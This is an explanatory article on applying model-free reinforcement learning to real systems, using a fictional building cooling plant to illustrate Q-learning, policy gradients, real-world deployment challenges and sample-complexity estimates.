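# Applying model-free reinforcement learning to real systems: large state spaces, data poisoning, adversarial noise and explainability

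## How model-free reinforcement learning produces a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems that require a series of decisions, where each decision affects the situation that follows. A program called the agent acts on a system, observes the result and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A model-free agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to more reward, without estimating how the system moves from one situation to the next. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action.

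A hypothetical cooling plant for a large office building illustrates the terms. It has 20 sensors, which measure quantities such as water temperature, flow rate, outdoor humidity and electrical load. It also has 5 setpoints, which are the target values that the plant's ordinary controllers track. Each setpoint has 3 levels, so the agent chooses among 3⁵ = 243 joint actions. It decides every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year.

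The plant and all its figures are fictional, but the setting is realistic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind and Google at two facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent recommends setpoints to the existing controllers and hands control back to the building's standard operating sequence when none of its available actions is safe. The survey treats the result as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, which seems right.

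### States, rewards and returns

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial for control engineers, write it as five items, (S, A, p, r, γ):

- S is the state space, the set of all situations the agent can be in.
- A is the set of actions, 243 of them at the plant.
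- p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- r(s, a) is the reward for that step.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards.

Control engineers call the environment the "plant" and the agent the "controller", and they minimise a cost where reinforcement learning maximises a reward.

The Markov assumption is that the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. Twenty sensor readings do not fully meet it, because they leave out the heat stored in the building's concrete and the dirt accumulating inside a condenser. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two common fixes: give the policy the last few observations instead of only the latest, or use a network with an internal memory. Incomplete observation is one of several known obstacles on real systems.

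The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the plant's reward is minus the dollars spent on electricity in the last five minutes, minus another $10 whenever a room leaves its comfort band. A typical interval costs $4. The discount factor γ determines how far into the future rewards count. Murphy's rule of thumb is that γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of about T steps. At γ = 0.99 that is 100 decisions, or a little over eight hours. The agent would then undervalue chilling a water tank at 2 a.m. for use at 2 p.m., because a saving twelve hours away counts for less than a quarter of its value. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the horizon to about three and a half days, but makes every estimate depend on a longer chain of future events.

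### Q-learning

One family of methods learns the value of actions and derives the policy from those values. The Q-function gives these values, where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. If the agent had the Q-function of the best possible policy, it could simply look up the 243 values for the current state and take the action with the highest value.

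Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, the best-known way to estimate that function, in 1989. The agent starts with arbitrary values and corrects one of them after each transition, that is, after each record (s, a, r, s′) of a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state, and η (eta) is a step size between 0 and 1. The term r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, a revised estimate that combines the reward received with the new state's current estimated value. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the target and the old estimate.

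In one update at the plant, the current estimate for some state and action is Q(s, a) = −400, the discounted total of spending $4 every five minutes forever at γ = 0.99. The agent takes the action, the electricity costs $4, and the plant reaches a state whose best action has a value of −390. The target is −4 + 0.99 × (−390) = −390.1, so the error is −390.1 − (−400) = 9.9. The error is positive because the action turned out somewhat better than the agent had estimated. With η = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, rising by 0.99 to −399.01.

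The method is model-free because this calculation uses the state the plant actually reached instead of the transition probabilities p. Repeating the calculation averages over the possible next states, which would otherwise require a model.

Each update uses information from only one step ahead, so a reward affects the values of earlier states slowly. Murphy gives an example with three states in a row, a reward of 1 for leaving at the far end, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. After the first episode, only the last state has a useful value, 1. After the second, the middle state has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the first state has a value of 0.81. At the plant, a room may overheat an hour after a bad decision, which is twelve steps later.

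The agent must also try actions that look inferior, or it will never find out whether any of them are better. The simplest scheme picks the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, the plant would run on a randomly drawn setting about 29 times a day. A building manager would not accept that, which is one reason engineers train in simulators or from logs. Q-learning suits logs well because it can learn from transitions that another controller produced, including a conventional one.

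A table of values works only when there are few states, so it can't handle twenty continuous sensors. Practitioners instead use a neural network that takes the readings as input and estimates Q for each action, and they train it to reduce the squared temporal-difference error. Experience in one state then changes the estimates in others. This is the purpose of function approximation, but it also causes problems, and the guarantee that Q-learning converges on the best values holds for a table but not for a neural network. The deep Q-network that made this approach famous on Atari games chose among 4 to 18 actions, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, while the plant has 243.

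### Policy gradients and actor-critic methods

Finding the highest Q-value is easy with 243 candidates and much harder if the setpoints can take any value in a range. Policy gradient methods avoid that search. They write the policy directly as a network π(a | s) with adjustable parameters θ, which gives a probability to each action, and they change θ in whatever direction raises the expected return J(θ). The direction is:

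∇J(θ) = E [ Σ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. The algorithm runs the policy, records the actions taken, and makes each one more or less probable in proportion to the return that followed it.

An engineer can compute this gradient without knowing how the plant responds. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the plant's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The plant's terms don't depend on θ, so their derivatives with respect to θ are zero, leaving only the policy's terms, which the engineer knows.

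The method is noisy because a run's return depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and luck, as well as the action under study. At the plant every return is negative, so the raw formula lowers the probability of every action the agent tries, and favours good actions only by lowering theirs less. Subtracting a baseline, such as the usual return from a state, helps with both problems. If the usual return is −400 and this run brought −380, the agent multiplies by +20 instead of −380, and the action becomes more probable. The subtraction leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and can greatly reduce the scatter around it.

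An actor-critic method trains a second network, the critic, to supply the baseline for the policy, which is called the actor. The critic estimates V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy, and learns it from temporal-difference errors, much as Q-learning does. The critic's estimate can also replace the return from the rest of the run, so that the actor learns from r + γV(s′) − V(s) after every step without waiting for the full return. With V(s) = −400, V(s′) = −390 and r = −4, that signal is again 9.9. Murphy describes the full return as unbiased but high in variance, and the one-step signal as lower in variance but biased by errors in the critic's estimates.

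Most current algorithms are related to these. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces deep Q-networks, actor-critic methods and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a popular policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy) back to temporal-difference learning. A flaw in how value estimates are computed from other value estimates can therefore affect nearly all of these algorithms.

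### What is gained and lost without a model

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent instead uses its transitions to estimate p(s′ | s, a) and the reward, and then plans with this estimated model. It can plan at each decision by simulating candidate sequences of setpoints, taking the first step of the best one, and repeating the process five minutes later. Alternatively, it can use the model to simulate experience and train a policy on that.

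Model-free methods have two advantages over planning with a model. Good models of cooling equipment are hard to build, and a planner with a wrong model will choose actions for savings that do not exist, especially in states where it has little data. A model-free policy also needs little computation to run, since one pass through a network gives the action. Exhaustive planning over three decisions at the plant would have to compare 243³ sequences, more than 14 million, even without allowing for randomness in the plant's response, so practical planners compare only a sample of sequences.

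Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, report an early result in favour of model-free control. They trained a controller for a simulated data centre without giving it an explicit model of the cooling, and measured a 22% improvement over the model-based controller built into EnergyPlus, the simulator they used. They compared it with only that one controller, and only in simulation. The method is also model-free only in the sense that the learning algorithm had no model. EnergyPlus is itself a model that somebody had to write, and the policy can inherit its errors.

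The main disadvantage of model-free learning is that it needs more data. Murphy notes that strong model-free agents for Atari need millions of frames, many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes, and that OpenAI's robot hand needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to handle a Rubik's cube. The plant takes nine and a half years to produce a million transitions. A model-based agent typically needs fewer because it can learn about the physics from every transition, whatever the reward was. It also adapts more easily. If the electricity tariff changes, a planner can use the new prices at once with its existing model, whereas a model-free policy has the old prices built into its values and must be retrained.

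The other loss, of built-in guarantees, matters more to an operator. Schoellig and colleagues compare families of learning-based control by the guarantees they support, such as stability or staying within constraints. They list model-free reinforcement learning's guarantees as "none intrinsic" and note that it does not explicitly model its own estimation error. For model-based methods they list several routes to safety, including filters that check an action before it reaches the equipment. An engineer can still limit a model-free policy from outside, as the handback in the commercial cooling trials did, but the training procedure does not supply those limits.

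### Operational trust

Operational trust is an operator's justified reliance on a policy to stay within stated limits under stated conditions. For the plant, the limits might be a comfortable temperature range for every room and a minimum water temperature that protects the chillers. The conditions might be a range of outdoor weather with all 20 sensors working. Reliance is justified when it is based on evidence about this policy, and a few months without problems are weak evidence if they included no heatwave.

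A high return does not ensure that a policy keeps rooms within their comfort bands. If a policy let a room leave its band in one interval out of a thousand, there would be about 105 breaches a year. The penalties would total $1,050 against an electricity bill of some $420,000, changing the return by only a quarter of one per cent. A policy that caused all of those breaches but saved 1% on energy would therefore earn a higher return than one that did neither.

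An operator who has to decide whether to switch such a policy on therefore has four questions to ask.

1. Did learning converge? The agent builds its value estimates partly out of its own earlier estimates, and these can drift, or settle on a mediocre policy while the training curve looks flat and reassuring.
2. Was the training data sound? The update rule takes the logged reward and next state at face value. A faulty meter and a deliberate forgery enter the calculation in the same way.
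3. Do small input changes matter? If two settings have values of −399.0 and −399.1, a slight shift in one temperature reading can swap them, and the two settings may do very different things to the chillers.
4. Can anyone say why the policy acts as it does? The network gives 243 numbers or probabilities, with no reasons attached.

Adversarial noise and explainability are concerns for any controller that runs on a neural network, however it was trained. Large state spaces and data poisoning are harder problems for model-free learning than for model-based learning. An engineer can test a learned model of the plant by comparing its temperature predictions for five minutes ahead with the later thermometer readings. A Q-value predicts discounted cost over many hours under a particular policy, which no instrument at the plant measures directly.

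## Checking whether a real system suits model-free learning

Before training, an engineer has to decide whether the system suits model-free learning. A common starting point is the list of nine challenges in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019), written at Google and DeepMind. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reordered the list and reported experiments on eight of the nine. The journal version, *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, appeared in 2021. The researchers drew the nine challenges from their own difficulties with real systems, so the list reflects the judgement of experienced practitioners rather than a count of what made projects fail.

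### Nine questions for the owner

An owner can turn each challenge into a question and answer it before training starts. The right-hand column gives the answers for the fictional cooling plant.

| Challenge | Question for the owner | The cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Limited samples | How many decisions can the system supply, and what does a bad one cost? | 105,120 a year; bad ones overheat rooms |
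| Delays | How long until an action takes effect, and until a sensor reports it? | Up to an hour, or 12 decisions |
| Large state and action spaces | How many readings and actions are there, and do similar actions have similar effects? | 20 readings, 243 related actions |
| Constraints | Which limits must hold, and has anyone written them down? | Comfort bands, minimum water temperature |
| Partial observability and change | What matters that no sensor measures, and what drifts? | Heat in the concrete, dirt in the condenser |
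| Several or unclear objectives | What would you give up for a lower bill? | Comfort and chiller wear, at unknown rates |
| Real-time response | How quickly must the policy answer? | Within five minutes |
| Learning from logs | What records exist, and how varied were the actions? | Years of records, few of the 243 settings |
| Explainability | Who must accept the policy, and what do they need to know? | The building manager and the maintenance crew |

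Only response time is not a problem for the plant, since a network needs far less than five minutes to produce an action. But the slow pace limits how much experience the engineer can collect, because the plant cannot run faster than real time.

The plant's 243 actions should also be easier to learn than their number suggests. In the 2019 paper, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that millions of related actions are much easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones, because the agent has to sample each unrelated action often enough to judge it separately. The plant's actions are related because each one sets the same five setpoints, choosing one of three ordered levels for each. What the agent learns about a slightly warmer water setpoint should therefore carry over to many of the combinations that include it.

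Data is a harder problem. Suppose the plant has three years of logs, or 315,360 transitions, but the existing controller only ever used 12 of the 243 settings. The logs then contain no direct evidence about the other 231, and more years of logs from the same controller would not help. This affects whether the project can start, because owners usually require a minimum level of performance before they let a new controller run the equipment. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore suggest measuring "warm-start performance", the return of a policy trained only on the previous controller's logs.

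For constraints, they recommend stating the limits separately from the reward, in what mathematicians call a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ, for k = 1, …, K

Here R(π) is the return of policy π, Cₖ(π) is the total it accumulates against limit k, and Vₖ is the highest total the owner will accept. At the plant, C₁ could count comfort breaches in a year, with V₁ = 20. The $10 penalty described earlier let a policy commit 105 breaches for a total penalty of $1,050. The constraint rules out any policy that averages more than 20, however much energy it saves. Finding the limits is difficult in practice. Operators often take them for granted and never write them down, and the logs contain few violations to learn from because the old controller avoided them.

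The 2019 paper advises against relying on a watchdog, a conventional controller that takes over when the policy crosses a limit, though many owners will say they have one. The 2020 paper explains that if the learner has no information about the limits, training can produce a policy that depends on the watchdog. At the plant, such a policy might lower the water to its minimum temperature every afternoon and rely on the conventional controller to take over.

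Experience on live equipment supports parts of the list. Mankowitz, a co-author of the 2019 paper, and his colleagues on the commercial cooling trials describe difficulties with constraint satisfaction, learning from offline data and evaluation. The first two are on the list. Evaluation has no entry of its own, although an owner needs to measure whether the new policy beats the old one before deciding between them.

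The nine challenges do not include deliberate attacks or data poisoning (tampering with the training data). The faults on the list are accidental, such as stuck sensors, missing readings and random noise, whereas an attacker would choose the reading and the moment that do the most damage. The papers come closest to addressing this with the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent prepares for the worst transition probabilities within a stated set. That helps if the plant behaves differently from expected, but it offers no protection against a forged log. Owners should add a tenth question about who can alter the sensor readings, the logs or the reward.

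### The experiments of 2020

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built eight of the challenges into a set of simulated tasks, the realworldrl-suite, and tested two model-free algorithms from 2018 on it. D4PG is an actor-critic method whose critic estimates the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. DMPO has a similar critic, but to improve its policy it samples several actions in a state, gives more weight to those for which the critic estimates high returns, and trains the policy to reproduce the weighted sample. The researchers didn't test explainability because they saw no simple way to score it objectively.

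The four tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Each algorithm trained for 30,000 episodes on each task, with 5 random seeds. If each episode were one day at the plant, 30,000 episodes would take 82 years.

The most useful experiment combined all the difficulties except safety constraints and competing objectives. The easy setting delayed actions and observations by three steps and rewards by ten, gave each sensor a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for a step, and added a little random noise. The hard setting had delays of nine steps, much stronger noise, and a 10% chance of sensor faults, which lasted ten steps. A near-perfect run scores about 1,000. D4PG's average returns were as follows.

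| Setting | Cart and pole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

The easy levels were chosen so that an agent facing any one difficulty alone still came close to its best score. Together, the same difficulties reduced the walker's return by almost half and the humanoid's by nearly nine-tenths. DMPO did no better, and its humanoid score fell from 788 to 1.3 on the easy setting. An owner whose answers to the checklist are "a bit of delay", "a few unreliable sensors" and "some wear" should therefore not dismiss them just because each would be harmless alone.

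These scores poorly predict what an engineer would get today. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe their agents as naive learners that were not designed to handle these problems. The latest delayed observation doesn't show which recent actions have yet to take effect, so giving the policy a short input history would help here too, provided that it includes past actions. Delays also do much more harm in these tasks than in a building, because a late reaction makes a walker fall over but lets a room warm by only a fraction of a degree.

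Tests of each difficulty on its own are more informative about the plant. Late rewards did little harm until the delay reached about 100 steps, except on the humanoid, but performance fell quickly as observations or actions were delayed. A building network that delivers temperature readings 15 minutes (three steps) late may therefore be a more urgent problem than an electricity meter that reports hours late. Sensors that stuck at their last value and sensors that dropped out and sent zero both significantly reduced final performance, but small amounts of sticking did less damage than small amounts of dropout. That makes sense at the plant, where a water temperature from five minutes ago is roughly right but a reading of 0 °C is badly wrong.

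Changes in the equipment could be worse. A policy trained under fixed conditions failed completely in many cases when a physical property such as friction or limb length changed. Training across a range of values was possible but slowed learning.

The results on logged data should worry an owner who plans to learn from logs. The logs came from policies at roughly 75% of full performance. D4PG, trained on the logs alone, failed on every task. Critic regularised regression is designed for logs and copies the recorded actions that its critic rates better than average. It reached a decent level on the walker and the quadruped but failed on the other two tasks. Larger logs made no significant difference. When the logs came from the easy combined setting, only the quadruped policy learned anything useful, and it remained well short of the best.

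### Why extra random inputs prove little

When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added 10, 20 or 50 dummy readings to the state, final performance barely changed, which seems to contradict the idea that large state spaces are hard. Each reading was a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The walker took slightly longer to learn, but the cart, walker and quadruped all still reached their best scores. The number of state dimensions was the only difficulty that D4PG handled well even at the benchmark's hard setting.

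Results with dummy readings do not show that 50 more real sensors would be harmless. The dummy readings are unrelated to the system, the actions or the reward, so the best policy ignores them. A network can learn to do that by shrinking the weights on those inputs towards zero. The dummy readings also do not change the number of situations that require different actions.

Real sensors are installed because their readings matter. Suppose the plant gains ten signals, each showing whether a particular pump is out of service. If each signal can change the right decision, the policy must handle 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of pump states, many of which may never have occurred in the logs. Ten random numbers add no such combinations. The experiment tests whether an agent can filter out irrelevant inputs, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about how much experience an agent needs in a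 large state space. It also left the action space unchanged.

In the unperturbed runs, the quadruped learned faster than the walker, despite having 78 observations and 12 action dimensions to the walker's 18 and 6, because a four-legged robot is much harder to topple. The humanoid, which is unstable and has 67 observations and 21 action dimensions, learned slowly. The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, which also depends on how well the system tolerates mistakes. A large building with working local controllers tolerates them fairly well.

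### How the list stands in 2026

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that deep reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly where the agent could practise extensively, on the system or in an accurate simulator, and where little changed afterwards. For example, an agent that beat champion human players of the racing simulator Gran Turismo trained entirely in simulation and then raced as a fixed policy. They concentrate on two problems in other settings, where data for exploration is scarce and large changes force people to redesign the learner and deploy it again.

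The survey's evidence transfers only loosely to a chiller because it covers systems that interact with people, such as health apps, whose users may leave for good after one irritating message too many. Still, the second problem extends the original list and matters to any owner. HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, went through four deployments, starting with sedentary adults and moving on to people with high blood pressure and then people with obesity. Such changes go further than the gradual wear in the 2020 experiments because the available actions and measurements can change too. If the cooling plant gains a sixth setpoint with three levels, the number of joint actions rises from 243 to 729, and the old network has too few outputs. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mentioned changing state and action spaces only as a possible addition, but Gazi and colleagues treat redesign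 as a normal part of running the system, so the owner should budget for more than one training project.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a physical heating network at the ETA Research Factory, a German testbed. The network has two combined heat and power units (gas engines that produce heat and electricity), a boiler and a controllable storage tank. Every three minutes, the agent picked one of three settings for each of these four units, giving 3⁴ = 81 joint actions. It learned by PPO, the policy gradient method described earlier, in a simulator that the engineers had calibrated against the real network. Over a two-day check, the simulator's total electrical energy was off by 6% and its gas energy by 5%.

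The engineers then compared the agent with the network's existing rule-based controller.

| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Real, 3 days: rules | Real, 3 days: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
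| Run length of heat and power units (hours; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the learned policy cut costs by 18%. On the real network, it cost about 4% more than the rule-based controller and let the temperature fall three times as far below target. The trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the small difference in cost could be due to chance, though the difference in temperature is harder to dismiss. The policy ran stably, with the rule-based controller ready to take over if the temperature of a buffer tank left its limits.

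The policy's use of the equipment is as informative as its scores. It kept the storage tank permanently active, switched often between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. This steadied the temperatures but did not respond to hourly swings in electricity prices, which were the main reason to have a controllable tank. Lademann and colleagues blame the reward weights, the lack of forecasts among the policy's inputs, and a discount factor that undervalued later savings. The engineers had chosen the inputs and reward weights when they formulated the problem. They had searched for a good discount factor along with other training settings, and evaluated the results by undiscounted return.

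With a decision every three minutes, a day contains 480 decisions, so a one-day horizon requires a discount factor of γ = 1 − 1/480, or about 0.998. A one-week horizon requires about 0.9997. The common default of 0.99 covers only five hours, which is too short to plan around a daily price cycle. Making decisions less often would reduce the number of steps in the horizon, but the controller would react more slowly.

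Forecasts can help with the missing inputs. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a PPO agent for four chillers that serve nine buildings at an Australian university. The agent uses predictions of each building's cooling demand and repeatedly looks ahead over a moving window. The paper reports power savings of up to 28% over a rule-based controller and 8% over a version of the agent without the moving window. The 8% is the better measure of what the moving window contributed.

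Most of these formulation problems also arise when an engineer plans with a model, because a planner also needs weights for comfort and cost, a horizon and a demand forecast. But a planner can use corrected weights immediately, just as it can use a new tariff, while retraining a model-free policy often involves a new search for good training settings. A mistake in the formulation therefore takes more work to correct under model-free learning, even when it has nothing to do with the learning method.

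### When another controller is the better choice

A conventional controller is preferable when the system's behaviour is well understood and the existing rules already perform well. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025) describes traditional methods as effective for known dynamics and structured environments. These include PID control, which corrects an error according to its size, accumulation and rate of change, and model predictive control, which plans with a model and replans at every step. The review says that such methods rely on accurate models. That is true of model predictive control, but technicians routinely tune PID controllers without a model, which is much of their appeal.

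The possible savings must also cover the cost of the project, including a simulator or a logging campaign, a supervised trial, monitoring and later redesigns. Cutting the plant's electricity bill by 9% to 13%, as in the live commercial trials, would save roughly $38,000 to $55,000 a year. For a plant a tenth of the size, better rules are almost certainly the wiser purchase.

Model-based control is the better choice when data is scarce but the physics is predictable, when prices or priorities change often, or when the controller must check a limit before acting. The plant fits this description rather well, and its five-minute interval leaves plenty of time to compute a plan. Google's data-centre cooling, the best-known cooling example, may also be model-based control. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite it as motivation for their list, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does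 not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that the controller was not predictive control.

The need for a simulator further weakens the case for model-free learning. Its main attraction is that nobody has to model the system, yet all the comparable energy projects that Lademann and colleagues review used a simulation model for training. An owner with an accurate simulator should first check whether a planner could use it directly. A detailed thermal simulation may run too slowly for a planner to compare many plans between decisions. Training a policy in advance then makes sense, because the slow computation happens before the policy goes into service.

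The case for model-free learning is strongest when the system is hard to model well enough for planning, an accurate simulator or varied logs are available, the equipment changes slowly, and a trusted controller can take over without harm. The cooling plant has a trusted controller, but it has no validated simulator and its logs cover only 12 of 243 settings. Its owner should first improve the existing rules or try predictive control, while varying the setpoints within safe limits so that the logs become useful for learning later.

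## Estimating how much experience a large state space demands

Before committing to a model-free project, an engineer should estimate how many transitions training will take and how long the system needs to produce them. Researchers have worked out fairly precise answers for one simple case, a table that stores a separate value for each state and action. The cooling plant has far too many states for a table, but the tabular results show how much experience the agent would need if it could not generalise from one state to another.

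### When tabular Q-learning converges

In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that tabular Q-learning converges on the best possible values with probability 1. The agent must keep trying every action in every state without end, and its step sizes must shrink at the right rate. The course notes *Q-Learning* give the step-size condition, which applies to every state-action pair:

Σ ηₜ = ∞ and Σ ηₜ² < ∞

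The infinite sum lets the agent correct an early estimate, however wrong it was, and the finite sum of squares makes random variation average out. Steps of 1/t meet both conditions. A constant step of 0.1, as in the earlier example, violates the condition on squares, so the estimates keep fluctuating. Steps of 1/t² shrink too fast, so half the weight always stays on the first target.

The guarantee also requires finite numbers of states and actions, and visiting all of them endlessly is difficult on real equipment. At the plant, the agent would have to keep trying settings that overheat rooms on the hottest days. If the owner forbids those settings, the agent can only learn the best of the permitted ones.

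Convergence can also be too slow to be useful, so a proof of convergence is little help in planning a project. If a state's only action leads back to itself with a fixed reward, and γ = 0.99, the target contains 99% of the old error. An update with step size 1/t therefore multiplies the error by 1 − 0.01/t, and halving the error takes about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, updates. Step sizes of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) also meet both conditions, but they halve the error in 100 updates.

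### What the sample bounds require

Sample complexity is the number of transitions an agent must observe to reach a stated quality. In the bounds below, ε is the error allowed in the values, not the exploration probability used earlier or the limit on input changes in robustness tests.

Most of this theory assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for whichever state and action the engineer requests. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the table has S states and A actions. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, prove that plain Q-learning brings every value within ε of the truth after a number of samples on the order of

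SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

This ignores logarithmic factors and holds for ε up to 1. A model-based method does better. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analyse a learner that counts transitions, estimates the probabilities from the counts and solves the estimated model. It needs only the third power:

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

The powers reflect how errors accumulate over the horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. With n samples per pair, the random error in predicting the next state's value is about σ/√n, where σ is the spread of that value. Over H steps the errors add up to Hσ/√n. Values can be as large as H, and cautiously setting σ = H gives an n of about H⁴/ε². Azar and colleagues showed that this estimate is too high. The whole return also lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H², and this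 total is divided among the H steps. The variance per step is therefore about H and σ is about √H, which reduces n to H³/ε².

Plain Q-learning does not achieve this reduction because its target takes the maximum over noisy estimates. If two actions are both worth −400 and the current estimates are −390 and −410, the maximum is −390, which is too high, and this error carries over into the value estimates of earlier states. Li and colleagues show that the third power is enough with a single action, where there is nothing to maximise over. They also construct a system with four states and two actions on which plain Q-learning provably needs the fourth power.

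Variance-reduced Q-learning, a model-free method, brings the dependence on 1/(1 − γ) back to the third power. It periodically averages many samples at a fixed reference estimate, then learns only the smaller differences from that estimate. The extra factor of 100 at γ = 0.99 therefore comes from plain Q-learning, not from model-free learning in general. A model of a real chiller saves data because the same physics applies in every state, but in a table of unrelated entries, learning what one action does in one state doesn't help estimate any other entry.

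Azar and colleagues also argued that no method can improve on the third power, and published a longer version of the argument in 2013. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in that proof. For example, it treats samples from one pair as uninformative about the others, although all the pairs in its test systems share an unknown parameter. Zurek and Chen prove a replacement for methods that fix the number of samples per pair in advance, and cite a 2020 result by Feng and colleagues that establishes the same limit for methods that choose their samples as they go. The limit therefore appears to hold.

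The systems that make learning this hard resemble a machine that earns a reward of 1 at every step until it trips, and nothing afterwards. Actions differ only slightly in the chance of a trip. At γ = 0.99, an action with a 1% chance per step has a value of about 50.3, and one with a 0.96% chance has a value of about 51.3. An engineer needs about 62,000 trials of one action to reduce the standard error of its estimated trip chance to 0.04 percentage points, the difference between the two actions, and must repeat this for every action in every state.

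### The cost in years of operation

Suppose the engineer shrinks the plant to a table of 10,000 state-action pairs. With 243 actions, that leaves 41 states, fewer than the 64 that six on/off readings can distinguish. Let the discount factor γ be 0.99 and the error ε be 1, which is 1% of the largest possible value. If an interval at the plant never costs more than $20, an error of 1 corresponds to $20 of discounted cost, or 5% of the usual $400. That is accurate enough to detect a saving of 9% to 13%, but not a much smaller one.

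| Basis of the estimate | Samples | Years at 105,120 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Third-power scaling, constants and logarithms ignored | 10¹⁰ | 95,000 |
| Fourth-power scaling (plain Q-learning), constants and logarithms ignored | 10¹² | 9.5 million |
| Proved necessary on the hardest systems, constants included | 1.4 million | 14 |
| Proved sufficient on any system, constants included | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 billion |

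The last two rows follow from theorems by Zurek and Chen, with a 5% chance of failure. In these rows, the policy's return must be within 1 of the best possible. This is a stricter requirement than accurate value estimates, because an agent that picks actions from values with an error of ε can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) of return. Here that loss could reach 200, twice the largest possible value.

The gap between 14 years and 2 billion years shows how loose the constants in such proofs are, so the scaling figures are better for comparisons than for estimating the total experience needed. Halving the error requires four times as many samples. At the same absolute error, raising γ to 0.999 so that the agent can plan over several days requires 1,000 times as many samples under the third-power bound and 10,000 times as many under the fourth-power bound.

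All four rows also assume that the engineer can sample any pair on request, but in a real plant the weather and the occupants determine which states occur and in what order. Each pair needs about a million samples under the third-power scaling. If a pair comes up only once in a million decisions, collecting that many samples takes 10¹² decisions, or 9.5 million years.

The full plant has twenty sensors with ten levels each, which gives 10²⁰ states and 2.4 × 10²² state-action pairs. Visiting each pair just once would take 2.3 × 10¹⁷ years. Cutting every sensor to two levels leaves about a million states, but one visit per pair would still take 2,400 years. Each added sensor multiplies the number of states, a problem the mathematician Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality.

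Adding past observations to the input compensates for what the sensors miss, but it enlarges the state space further. Gazi and colleagues point out that an engineer can always satisfy the Markov assumption by treating the entire history as the state, but this state may be prohibitively large. At the plant, just the last three readings from each sensor would give 10⁶⁰ combinations.

### Generalising across states

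No project can visit 10²⁰ states, so the agent has to apply what it learns in a few of them to all the rest. Function approximation does this, though it can also make training unstable. In its simplest form, the engineer chooses d features of each state and action, such as the outdoor humidity multiplied by the water setpoint, and estimates Q as a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a)

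With 50 features, the agent has only 50 weights to learn. Ordinary regression would find them from a modest sample of noisy measurements of the best policy's Q-values, taken at well-chosen points. But to measure one of these values, the agent would have to take the action and then behave optimally for the rest of the horizon, which it has not yet learned to do.

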